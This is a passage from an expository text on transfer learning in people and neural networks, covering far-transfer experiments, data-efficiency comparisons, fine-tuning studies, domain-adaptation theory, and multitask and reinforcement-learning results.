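The experiment may also have made the analogy unusually hard to notice. Gick and Holyoak point out that a memory test encourages people to store the details of a story, such as its wording, while an analogy depends on the story's outline. A student who had studied the story as an example of how to solve problems might have done better. But Gick and Holyoak also note that students often fail to use in one class what they learned in another.

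### Attempts to train the whole mind

Some educators hope that chess or music lessons make children better at reasoning in general. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. This gap would also appear if people who already reasoned well were more likely to take up chess and stick with it, so researchers need experiments to test whether learning chess improves reasoning.

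Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments on children and young adolescents. On average, chess lessons seemed to raise cognitive and school test scores by 0.34 standard deviations, music lessons by 0.16, and training in working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time) by 0.12. But the benefit depended heavily on what the comparison group did, as the table shows (in standard deviations).

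| Training and what it might improve | Compared with children given no activity | Compared with children given another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music, on thinking and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on thinking and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.25 would be nearly four points and an effect of 0.03 less than half a point. Giving the comparison group an activity matters because children may try harder when they know they are getting something new and special. When both groups have an activity, far transfer almost disappears, but near transfer to other memory tasks remains. Only one chess study gave the comparison group an activity, and it found an effect of 0.10.

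Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), extended this to adults and to other kinds of training, including video games, with data from 21,968 participants. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, they estimated far transfer at zero for every kind of training and every age group, although working-memory training still improved performance on memory tasks. They attributed the early successes partly to small studies. The typical group had about 20 people, but reliably detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175.

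Bigand and Tillmann dispute the result for music. In *Near and far transfer*, they reanalysed the data from a 2020 review by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit from learning music. They say the review left out near-transfer effects for the children who learned music but kept them for the comparison groups. Their criticism doesn't affect the findings on working memory, which come from different studies.

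These results count heavily against treating the mind as a single optimiser that gets better at everything with practice. They are consistent with either a fixed set of specialists or a producer whose machinery doesn't improve with a few months of chess. Sala and colleagues go further and call the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition", which is a broad conclusion to draw from tests taken immediately after the training ended.

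### A few minutes or a few decades

The best reply to the sceptics is that these experiments test for transfer over too short a time. Gick and Holyoak's students had known their story for less than an hour. An adult learning a new job draws on decades of learning, much of it practised in many settings.

Controlled experiments also hide the effect of this older learning. Children who take chess lessons and children who don't can all read, count and follow instructions, and they use these skills in every test. Because both groups have these skills, researchers who compare their scores measure the value of the lessons but learn little about the value of everything the children learned before.

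Thorndike and Woodworth's own theory implies that this older learning could be very valuable. Suppose there are 1,000 useful elements in the world and every skill consists of 20 of them, chosen at random. Learning one skill gives you on average 2% of what another skill needs, which no experiment with 20 people in a group would pick up. If you learn 100 skills, the share of the next one that you already know is

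1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So you would find most of the next skill familiar, even though no two of your skills have much in common. Real skills don't share elements at random, so the figure is only an illustration. But it shows how far transfer between any two subjects could be nearly zero while an experienced adult still learns new things quickly. Sala and Gobet give examples of near transfer, such as switching from a Samsung phone to an iPhone. Human generality might consist largely of near transfer from a large stock of experience.

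The calculation assumes that you recognise the old elements in a new skill, and most of the students who memorised the general's story did not. Long practice may help people recognise them, but experiments that last an afternoon can't show whether it does. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci list nine ways in which a new situation can differ from the one where people learned. They think it is a mistake to seek a single figure for far transfer. They see substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but think many of the most important conditions remain untested.

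Researchers can also test how much earlier learning helps by making it useless. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer rely on familiar visual cues, such as what a ladder looks like. Players took far longer to finish the altered versions. This suggests that part of the professional gamer's lead over DQN came from the same kind of knowledge.

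### How much language a learner needs

The same problem affects the most popular comparison between human and machine learning, which counts words. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that the language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we count each token as a word, someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need

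400,000,000,000 ÷ (150 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 5,000 years

to say them all without a break.

Nobody hears speech day and night, so the gap for a real child is larger. A child who hears five million words a year, a rate consistent with the estimates that Hasson and colleagues cite, will have heard 50 million by the age of ten. GPT-3's training text was 8,000 times as long. Even a person who heard speech for a million waking hours, more than anyone has lived, would hear only nine billion words, about 2% of GPT-3's total. Developers have generally trained GPT-3's successors on more text.

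It is less clear what these numbers show about sample efficiency. GPT-3's text covered law, chemistry and many other subjects that a ten-year-old knows nothing about, so the network was learning much more than how to talk. Its developers also had little reason to limit the amount of text. Griffiths points out that people who build such systems can usually get more data, and that getting more data often works better than designing a learner that needs less. The developers may therefore have used far more text than the network needed for any one skill.

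A child also learns from more than words. When someone says "cup", there is often a cup in view, and the child can reach for it, drop it and see what happens. Children can look for the information they want, and adults choose examples for them. Griffiths treats teaching as a way to give a learner with little time the best data. A child might learn as much from fifty million well-chosen words as from a much larger number taken from the web, though no one knows how much larger.

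Griffiths compares evolution to pre-training on a larger dataset. He thinks a network learns in one step what humans acquire partly through evolution and partly in their own lifetimes. The comparison is only partly helpful, because evolution could have prepared children to expect that the world contains objects, or that words refer to things, but it couldn't have taught them English. English is too recent, so each child still has to learn it from a modest amount of speech. Evolution can supply an inductive bias, meaning anything besides the data that influences what a learner concludes. The no-free-lunch argument shows that every successful learner needs one. It is still a puzzle how a single bias can suit tasks as different as avoiding predators and filing tax returns.

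### Short lives and single brains

Griffiths attributes much of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, each has one brain with a fixed amount of computing power, and they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. The limit on time explains why people need strong inductive biases, because they have to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers without thousands of examples if they are to survive.

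People divide problems into parts because their computation is limited. Computer calculations have shown that any Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions fill an enormous table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They work in stages, such as completing one side, and memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves. Their method fits in a short booklet and uses extra moves to save a great deal of memory and calculation, which is a sensible trade for a brain. Griffiths calls the problem of making such trades meta-reasoning, or working out how to solve a problem before solving it. This is close to what Roitblat means by choosing a formulation.

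If this is right, people may build and combine small models because they lack the computing power to do anything else. A machine with far more computing power might reach the same breadth in another way. Step 3 of the argument would then describe how people do it but wouldn't show that a machine must do the same. But more computing power only postpones the problem, because on a large enough mutilated chessboard any computer would need the argument about colours too.

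The limit on communication suggests that some of what we call human generality belongs to groups. People can't copy one another's skills directly, so they teach, write and divide up the work. A Go player can learn from earlier generations' recorded games and advice, which contain much more play than one lifetime allows. When Pope's learner reads a book about an unfamiliar subject, somebody else has usually done the hardest part, including deciding which variables matter. To compare a person with a machine fairly, we would have to decide whether the person can use the knowledge other people have recorded.

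### What a theory still has to explain

The specialist view doesn't explain the rare successes. A few students did think of the story about the general while working on the tumour problem, with no hint and no surface similarity between the two. Shared elements can explain why the story was useful to them, but not how they found it among everything else they remembered. Wong and colleagues' account, in which people build small models on demand, also requires this retrieval step, and their system uses a language model for it.

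We also lack a way to identify the elements in advance. If researchers decide that two tasks share an element only after seeing learning carry over, no result can disprove the theory. It needs to predict, before anyone is tested, that C. will improve on longer lines and W. won't.

Learning speed would be the most direct evidence about a system that produces specialists. Ideally, researchers would give one group of people years of varied experience and another group years of narrow experience, then measure how much practice each needs to reach the same level at something new. Nobody can assign people to different childhoods, so psychologists rely on comparisons in which the effects of ability, schooling and upbringing are hard to separate. With neural networks, researchers can choose the whole training history, change one part of it and retrain from the same random starting parameters.

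## What transfer learning achieves and when it fails

Researchers can measure what transfer learning achieves by training two networks of the same design on the same new task, one already trained on an earlier task and the other starting from random parameters. If the pre-trained network learns faster or ends up performing better, the earlier training must be the reason. These comparisons measure the benefit of reusing the one model, which is all that transfer learning does according to step 4 of the argument about machine learning.

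### How engineers reuse a network

Many vision networks begin with ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An engineer might want to turn one of these networks into a detector of eye disease. The network's earlier layers convert an image into features, which are numbers describing it, such as how strongly it contains edges at a certain angle. The last layer, or head, combines the features into scores. We can write the output as

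f(x) = v · g_B(x),

where g_B(x) is the list of features, B stands for the parameters of the earlier layers, and v for those of the head.

The old head scores 1,000 kinds of object, so the engineer replaces it with a new one, whose parameters usually start out random. Linear probing then trains only v and keeps B frozen. Full fine-tuning trains v and B together. The engineer can also freeze some of the earlier layers and train the rest.

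Transfer learning often works well. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) cite a case in which pre-training on ImageNet raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 94% to 98%. They also point out that full fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting parameters. So pre-training can help only by leading gradient descent to a different solution, or to a similar one sooner. Fine-tuning produces a new model, whose parameters need not stay near the old ones.

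### A better start, less data or a higher score

Earlier training can improve a network's first attempts at a new task, reduce the data it needs to reach a given score, or raise its final score. It may do one of these without the others.

Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to name the shape, size and colour of a block figure on a grid of 64 squares. During pre-training, the figures appeared in only one half of the grid. The networks learned to name them perfectly there, but did no better than chance when the same figures appeared in the other half. As we saw with the canoe race, gradient descent changes a parameter in proportion to its input. The inputs from the empty half had always been zero, so the parameters attached to them had kept their random starting values.

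The researchers then trained the networks on the whole grid. Some of the pre-trained networks learned to name every shape in the new half within 100,000 trials, while networks without pre-training needed at least 600,000. Both kinds eventually got everything right. The earlier training had therefore given no better start and no higher final score, but it had greatly reduced the practice needed for the new half. (It had also taken two million trials, so it would pay off only if the network had several uses.)

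In another experiment, pre-training left out one of the nine shapes. At first the networks never named the missing shape correctly, which is worse than the 11% expected from guessing, because they had learned never to give that answer. Yet they recognised its colour and size perfectly, and with practice they learned its name faster than networks without pre-training. The first attempts alone would have suggested negative transfer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the networks had useful representations but couldn't connect new objects to them without further training. Similarly, Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the story about the general but often needed a hint to use it.

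Medical images are a harder test of whether pre-training raises the final score. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to decide from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes needed to see a specialist. They used ResNet-50, a standard design for ImageNet, and several simpler networks of their own, each with and without pre-training on ImageNet. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen eye that needs a specialist above one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%.

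| Network | Parameters | About 200,000 images, from scratch | About 200,000 images, pre-trained | 5,000 images, from scratch | 5,000 images, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

Pre-training made almost no difference when all the images were used. With only 5,000, it helped ResNet-50, but the simpler networks did nearly as well from scratch, so much of the benefit came from compensating for a network that was too large for the data. On chest X-rays, pre-training improved ResNet-50's scores for two conditions and lowered them for three, and all five changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

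Classifying ImageNet photographs has little in common with detecting eye disease. A photograph usually has one clear subject, while an early sign of disease may be a few tiny red dots. Raghu and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet reused features mainly in their lowest layers. When they kept only the typical size of the pre-trained parameters and discarded the features, training still became much faster. Some of the apparent benefit of transferred knowledge may therefore come from starting the parameters at a convenient scale.

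*Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) still describes the benefits of ImageNet pre-training for medical imaging as inconsistent, and ImageNet as a particularly poor match for grey-scale images. Pre-training on medical images might work better because they have more in common with the new task, but Raghu and colleagues tested only ImageNet. An AUC of 96.4% also left little room for improvement in their tests.

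### What pre-training is worth in data

If pre-training saves data, we can ask how much. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers on code in the programming language Python, some from scratch and others after pre-training on English text. For each pre-trained network, they worked out how much additional Python a network trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

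D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million characters,

or about 470 times as much Python as the network actually received. The researchers' graph for this network shows a factor of about 1,000, so the formula is a rough guide here. With ten times as much Python, the transferred data would grow by only half, and the factor would fall from 470 to about 70. Pre-training is therefore worth most when data for the new task are scarce.

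Some of this might not have been transfer, because text from the web can contain Python. Before fine-tuning, the largest networks performed as if they had already trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. When the researchers added that much Python to the text, the effective data grew by a factor of 4.5. It would have doubled if the text had already contained 0.3%. This suggests that the text contained only about 0.09%, which would explain less than a third of the effect.

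Hernandez and colleagues also found clear negative transfer. When Python data was plentiful, their smallest networks did better if trained from scratch than if pre-trained on text. The pre-trained networks still did worse when given 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. The researchers called this ossification and suspected that pre-training had left the parameters at values that further training couldn't easily correct. They hadn't tried many training settings, so better ones might have prevented it.

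Other formulas make different predictions. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses

L = (G + A·p^−α) · f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pre-training data plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants to fit. More pre-training shrinks A·p^−α towards zero but leaves G alone. Solving for the fine-tuning data that would give the same loss without pre-training shows that pre-training multiplies f by

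((G + A) / (G + A·p^−α))^(1/β).

This factor doesn't depend on f, whereas in the 2021 formula it falls as f grows. It also has a ceiling. If G and A were equal and β were 0.5, even unlimited pre-training would be worth no more than multiplying the fine-tuning data by four. So the constant G measures what a learner can get only from the new task.

The most extensive recent measurements concern transfer between human languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with networks of up to 8 billion parameters. In their formula, text in other languages counts as a fraction of the same amount in the target language. Leaving aside a discount for repeated text, the effective data are

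D_eff = D_target + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other·D_other.

If τ₁ were 0.2, ten billion words of Spanish would count as much as two billion words of Catalan. On language mixtures that weren't used to fit it, the formula explained 66% of the variation in loss with a single weight for all the other languages, and 82% with separate weights for three of the languages. How much transfers therefore depends on which languages are involved as well as how much text there is.

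The researchers also scored how much each language helped another. They trained a network on 42 billion tokens of one language, then counted how many tokens a network trained on an equal mixture of two languages needed to reach the same loss. The score is

(84 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion.

A score of zero means that the network still needed 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, but pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that don't averaged −0.39. Urdu and Pashto interfered strongly with every other language tested. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

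These results suggest that sharing one network often causes negative transfer, although adding languages did less harm to larger networks. Longpre and colleagues also report that whether to fine-tune a multilingual network or train a new one depends on the available computing power. It is less certain that their figures apply to the largest commercial models. They found only one developer's report, on Llama 3, that discusses how multilingual training scales, and it does so briefly. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) summarises earlier research on fine-tuning as showing that the benefits of transfer are predictable but depend on the task.

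### What theory can guarantee

All these formulas describe past measurements. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when we can expect a classifier trained on one kind of data, the source, to work on another, the target. Let *h* be a rule that answers yes or no, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target examples it gets wrong. Their bound is

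ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence *d* measures how much the source and target differ in ways that the learner's possible rules can detect. Any two rules that the learner could have learned may disagree more often on one kind of data than on the other. The largest difference between the two rates of disagreement, across all such pairs, is ½*d*. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) defines the last term, λ, as the smallest possible sum of a single rule's source error and target error.

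The proof is short. Let h* be that best single rule.

1. On a target example, *h* can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two rules disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On a source example, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
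4. Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms together are λ.

For example, a network that learned from tug-of-war might get 5% of new tug-of-war matches wrong. If ½d is 0.10 for canoe races and λ is 0.02, it will get at most 17% of the races wrong (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02). If λ is 0.40 instead, the limit rises to 55%. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so the bound no longer guarantees that the network does better than chance.

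This last term is the mathematical form of the worry about "one model". A large λ means that no single rule suits both sports, because any rule's errors on the two must add up to at least λ. With λ at 0.40, a rule that gets 5% of tug-of-war matches wrong must get at least 35% of canoe races wrong. But a high upper bound doesn't by itself prove failure. If ½d were 0.48 and λ only 0.02, the bound would again be 0.55, yet the network might predict every race correctly.

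A large λ also doesn't show that we need two networks. Suppose that being heavier helps in tug-of-war and hurts in canoe racing. A network given only the teams' weights can't predict both well. If we add an input that identifies the sport, one rule can favour the heavier side in tug-of-war and the lighter crew in canoe racing, so λ becomes small. But *d* becomes large, because two rules can now agree about every tug-of-war match and disagree about every canoe race, which makes ½d equal to 1. The network can represent the right rule, but the tug-of-war results don't determine which rule that is, and training more networks on the same results wouldn't help.

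Engineers sometimes try to reduce the divergence by training a network to produce similar features for the source and the target. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that this may not be enough, citing a finding that the best joint error was much higher with such features than with those of an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. For example, if we hid the sport from our network, tug-of-war and canoe racing would look more alike, but the network could no longer treat them differently.

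Fine-tuning uses a few examples from the target, which can provide the missing information. The bound covers every rule the learner could have learned, so it still holds for the fine-tuned network, but none of its terms measures how well the network fits the new examples. For example, if fine-tuning on canoe races made the network worse at tug-of-war, the bound on its canoe errors would rise even while those errors fell.

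### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Fine-tuning creates a similar problem when the new examples cover only part of the target. Suppose the head start that a side gets from its weight and practice determines how far it pulls the rope, and that the true distance in metres is

2 × weight lead + 2 × practice lead.

Our network predicts v · (a · weight lead + b · practice lead). Pre-training on other sports has set both *a* and *b* to 1, which is ideal, and the new head *v* starts at 0. We fine-tune the network to minimise squared error on matches between sides that had practised equally, so the practice lead is always zero.

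Linear probing changes only *v*, which rises to 2 and makes the predictions right for every match. Full fine-tuning changes both *v* and *a*, but never *b*, because its input is always zero. At each moment, *v* changes in proportion to *a*, and *a* in proportion to *v*. With very small steps, this keeps v² − a² at its starting value of −1. Training stops when v · a equals 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and a ≈ 1.60.

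| Method | v | a | b | Metres per unit of weight lead | Metres per unit of practice lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the new matches perfectly, but the fully fine-tuned network underrates practice. Stopping early wouldn't help, because *v* never rises above 1.25 during fine-tuning. We could instead use linear probing first, then full fine-tuning. The second stage would begin with *v* at 2 and no error to correct, so it wouldn't change the good features.

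Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for simple networks and tested it on ten pairs of image datasets. For each pair, they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on new images from that dataset and on out-of-distribution images from the other. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Images like those used for fine-tuning | Out-of-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
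| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on familiar images because it can't adapt the features to the new task. The two-step method was best on both kinds of image, which removed the trade-off in these tests, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the two kinds of image still differed by about 17 points. But full fine-tuning beat linear probing on out-of-distribution images when the pre-trained features were poorer or the two datasets were nearly the same.

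Like catastrophic interference, this damage comes from changing parameters to fit one set of examples without checking the effect on others. In these experiments, though, fine-tuning removed only part of the pre-trained network's out-of-distribution advantage over a network trained from scratch.

### From Breakout to Pong

The transfers discussed so far reuse features a network has learned. A player who moves from one video game to another may need to reuse relations between objects, even when the objects look different. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right to bounce a ball against bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down, and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent.

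Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018), in *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*, compared several deep networks with DORA, a neural network designed to learn relations. They published a fuller version with John Hummel, *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization* (2022). DORA transferred its skill like this:

1. It made random moves in 250 games of Breakout. By comparing the objects on the screen, it learned relations such as "right of" and "above", without any feedback.
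2. It then learned from the score which move suits which relation. When the ball is right of the paddle, for example, it should move right.
3. In its first game of Pong, it matched the available moves with those it knew. Moving up leaves the paddle above its old position, just as moving right leaves it to the right of its old position.
4. It carried the rule across this match and inferred that when the ball is above the paddle, it should move up.

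After learning Breakout, DORA played Pong well from the first game without further training, but the deep networks that had also learned Breakout played Pong badly. DQN, the deep network that struggled with Frostbite, had practised Breakout for 31,003 games, compared with DORA's 1,250. DORA used a program that picks out the objects on the screen, but some of the deep networks received the same objects as input and still failed. The result was similar when the systems learned Pong first.

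A further test supports the explanation. After DORA had learned Breakout, the researchers disabled the mechanism that attaches a relation to particular objects, and DORA could no longer transfer its skill to Pong. Transfer required both the learned relations and a way to apply them to a new ball and paddle.

DORA still depended on human help. The researchers told it which relations mattered for the game, including those between the ball and the paddle, so they did part of what Roitblat would call the problem formulation. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) tests a related model on Breakout, Pong and Demon Attack, which require the learner to consider an increasing number of possible relations. The evidence that DORA plays like a person is also thin, because the 2018 comparison used only two novices.

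The deep networks' scores on Pong measure only whether practice at Breakout gave them a better start. Huang and colleagues found that a network can fail completely at first and then learn much faster than one without earlier training. Testing for that here would have required comparing how quickly networks learned Pong with and without practice at Breakout.

When the deep networks trained on Pong, they forgot how to play Breakout. Replay and other methods can now prevent much of this forgetting, but they wouldn't help a network trained on Breakout play its first game of Pong any better. *Learning Rules from Rewards* went on to study relational learning, so it doesn't show whether ordinary deep networks can overcome this failure to transfer.

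Training on Breakout alone wouldn't lead a network to treat "right of" and "above" as versions of the same relation. In another experiment, Doumas and colleagues first had DORA learn relations from pictures of simple objects, and it then needed only 800 games of Breakout. They didn't prepare the deep networks this way because they believed that these networks don't benefit from training in another domain. The results on English and Python contradict that belief.

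## Whether training on many tasks produces skill at new ones

Hernandez and colleagues found that a network pre-trained on English text needed much less Python to train on, but some of that reduction may have come from Python already in the text. The same doubt applies to any network trained on many tasks. It may do well at a task because that task was in its training (coverage) or because training on other tasks helped (transfer). Only transfer would make it good at tasks that were not in its training.

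### Telling coverage from transfer

Suppose a laboratory trains a network to predict winners in ten sports, and the network gets 85% of new canoe races right. To find out why, the laboratory trains more networks of the same design, leaving out the canoe races, the other nine sports, or both. Here are two invented sets of results.

| Canoe races in training | Other nine sports in training | First set | Second set |
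|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 85% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 85% | 85% |

The laboratory's own network, in the last row, scores 85% in both sets, up from 50% before training, so we can't tell from this rise whether the other sports helped. In the first set they contributed nothing, because a network trained only on canoe races did just as well. In the second, a network trained on the other sports and no canoe races reached 75%. We can tell the two cases apart only by keeping the canoe data the same and adding or removing everything else.

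Even this comparison can mislead. A developer who trains a network on text from the web may not know whether the text includes canoe races. The network might also learn from the other sports only how to present its answers. If the marking program accepts only "left" or "right" and an untrained network writes a paragraph, practice at any sport will raise its score in canoeing.

### What sharing can save

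Tasks can help one another if they depend on the same features of the input. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, worked out how much data this can save. They write each task as f(h(x)), where the representation *h* is common to all the tasks and each task has its own *f*. The learner first uses *t* training tasks, with *n* examples each, to find *h*. It then keeps *h* and learns the new task's *f* from *m* examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible *f* and *h*, is at most

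(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t · C(F)) / (n · t)] + √[C(F) / m].

C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the representation and of each task's own part. For simple models, we can think of them as numbers of parameters. The number ν measures how well the training tasks cover the features. All *nt* examples help to learn *h*, so the new task needs only enough examples to learn its own *f*.

Suppose we have 1,000 measurements of the two sides in each match, and the winner in every sport depends on the same ten qualities, each a weighted sum of those measurements. Then C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10. With 100 sports and 11,000 matches in each, the first square root is √(11,000/1,100,000), or 0.1. With 1,000 matches in the new sport, the second is √(10/1,000), which is also 0.1. If ν is 1, the total is 0.2. A network that learned the new sport from scratch would need a weight for each of the 1,000 measurements.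 Its error would be about √(1,000/m), so it would need 25,000 matches to reach 0.2.

Now suppose that nearly all 100 sports depend on strength and hardly any on stamina, so that ν is only 0.1. The limit rises to 1.1, while learning from scratch with the same 1,000 matches gives 1.0. The theory then gives no reason to expect any benefit from the other sports. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020), which studies this linear case, also requires diverse tasks.

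Tripuraneni and colleagues credit Jonathan Baxter with the first general guarantees of this kind, in 2000. Baxter assumed that a random process generates the tasks. In a later analysis under the same assumption, the first term shrank only with more training tasks, not with more examples of the same ones. By assuming diversity instead, Tripuraneni and colleagues obtained a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows. But they also assume that one representation suits every task, including the new one, and that the inputs for all tasks come from the same distribution. We can use the theory to work out what sharing saves when tasks have a common structure, but we need experiments to find out whether, say, mathematics and law have one.

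### Early generalists

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Gato had trained on hundreds of tasks, and these included most of what it could do. But the paper also reports an experiment similar to the one with canoe races. The researchers held out four tasks, pre-trained smaller versions of Gato on different parts of the remaining data, and fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations of a held-out task.

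| Held-out task | Pre-trained on all the other data | Pre-trained on the same domain only | Pre-trained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a robot arm | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no pre-training |
| Foraging for apples in a 3D world | No better than same domain only | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
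| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no pre-training | Worse than no pre-training | Worse than no pre-training |

Training on other domains clearly helped in only two of the four cases. The researchers suspected that boxing didn't benefit because its images look so unlike the rest of the data. Training across domains also hurt performance on tasks that Gato had trained on. Gato beat the average human at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44.

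*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent that succeeded in 83% of attempts to pick up objects in scenes it hadn't seen, though picking up objects was not a new task for it.

Instruction tuning of language models gave more encouraging results. In this method, developers fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as "translate this sentence". In 2021, researchers at Google and a separate collaboration led by Hugging Face held out whole groups of tasks from this training. Tuning improved performance on the held-out tasks even when the prompt contained no examples (zero-shot). This is transfer, though some of the gain probably came from learning to treat the input as a request, since a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions.

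### When memorising gives way

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how many tasks a network needs to train on before it can do new ones. They used a version of the puzzle about dials and a meter, in which each task was a machine with eight dials and a slightly unreliable meter. A transformer had to predict readings from up to 16 earlier ones, and the researchers varied how many different machines appeared in training.

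Suppose the machines have only one dial, and every machine in training has a weight of either 1 or 3. A network then gets the lowest training loss by identifying which of the two weights a machine has. If we give it a new machine with a weight of 5, its estimate will settle at 3, however many readings it gets. Ridge regression, which allows any weight but penalises large ones, does better. With the dial at 1, a reading of 5 and the study's noise variance of 0.25, it estimates the weight at 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4. After ten such readings, the estimate is 50/(10 + 0.25), or about 4.9.

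With up to about 64 machines in training, the transformer behaved like the network limited to its old machines. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 machines, more data about the same machines brought the transformer closer to memorising them, but above that threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, the best method for new machines.

The transformer acquired this skill because it did not fully minimise its training loss. Memorising every machine would have lowered the loss a little further but made the transformer worse on new ones. Bigger networks needed more machines to reach the threshold, while a penalty on large parameters reduced the number needed. Optimising one set of parameters therefore led to general skill only when memorising was hard enough. The new machines also came from the same family as the training machines, and as we saw with lines and waves, a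 network that can choose between two families may be unable to combine them. Raventós and colleagues point out that instruction-tuning datasets are expensive and cover only a few domains.

### From mathematics to everything else

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve language models at reasoning. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. An attempt with reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, gets the score

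(r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts are right, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the two right ones and less likely to write answers like the six wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that already produces right answers some of the time.

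Mathematics suits this training because answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 or more open models and found that, for most of them, gains in mathematics did not transfer to other domains. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning using the correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

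| Tests | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other skills (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning improved all three averages, but about two thirds of its gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised that score even more. The programming result is better evidence, because reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 while imitation lowered it to 21.9. In the last row, most of the gap between the methods exists because imitation lowered the score. Reinforcement learning also changed the network's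 internal activity less, perhaps because the model learned from its own answers.

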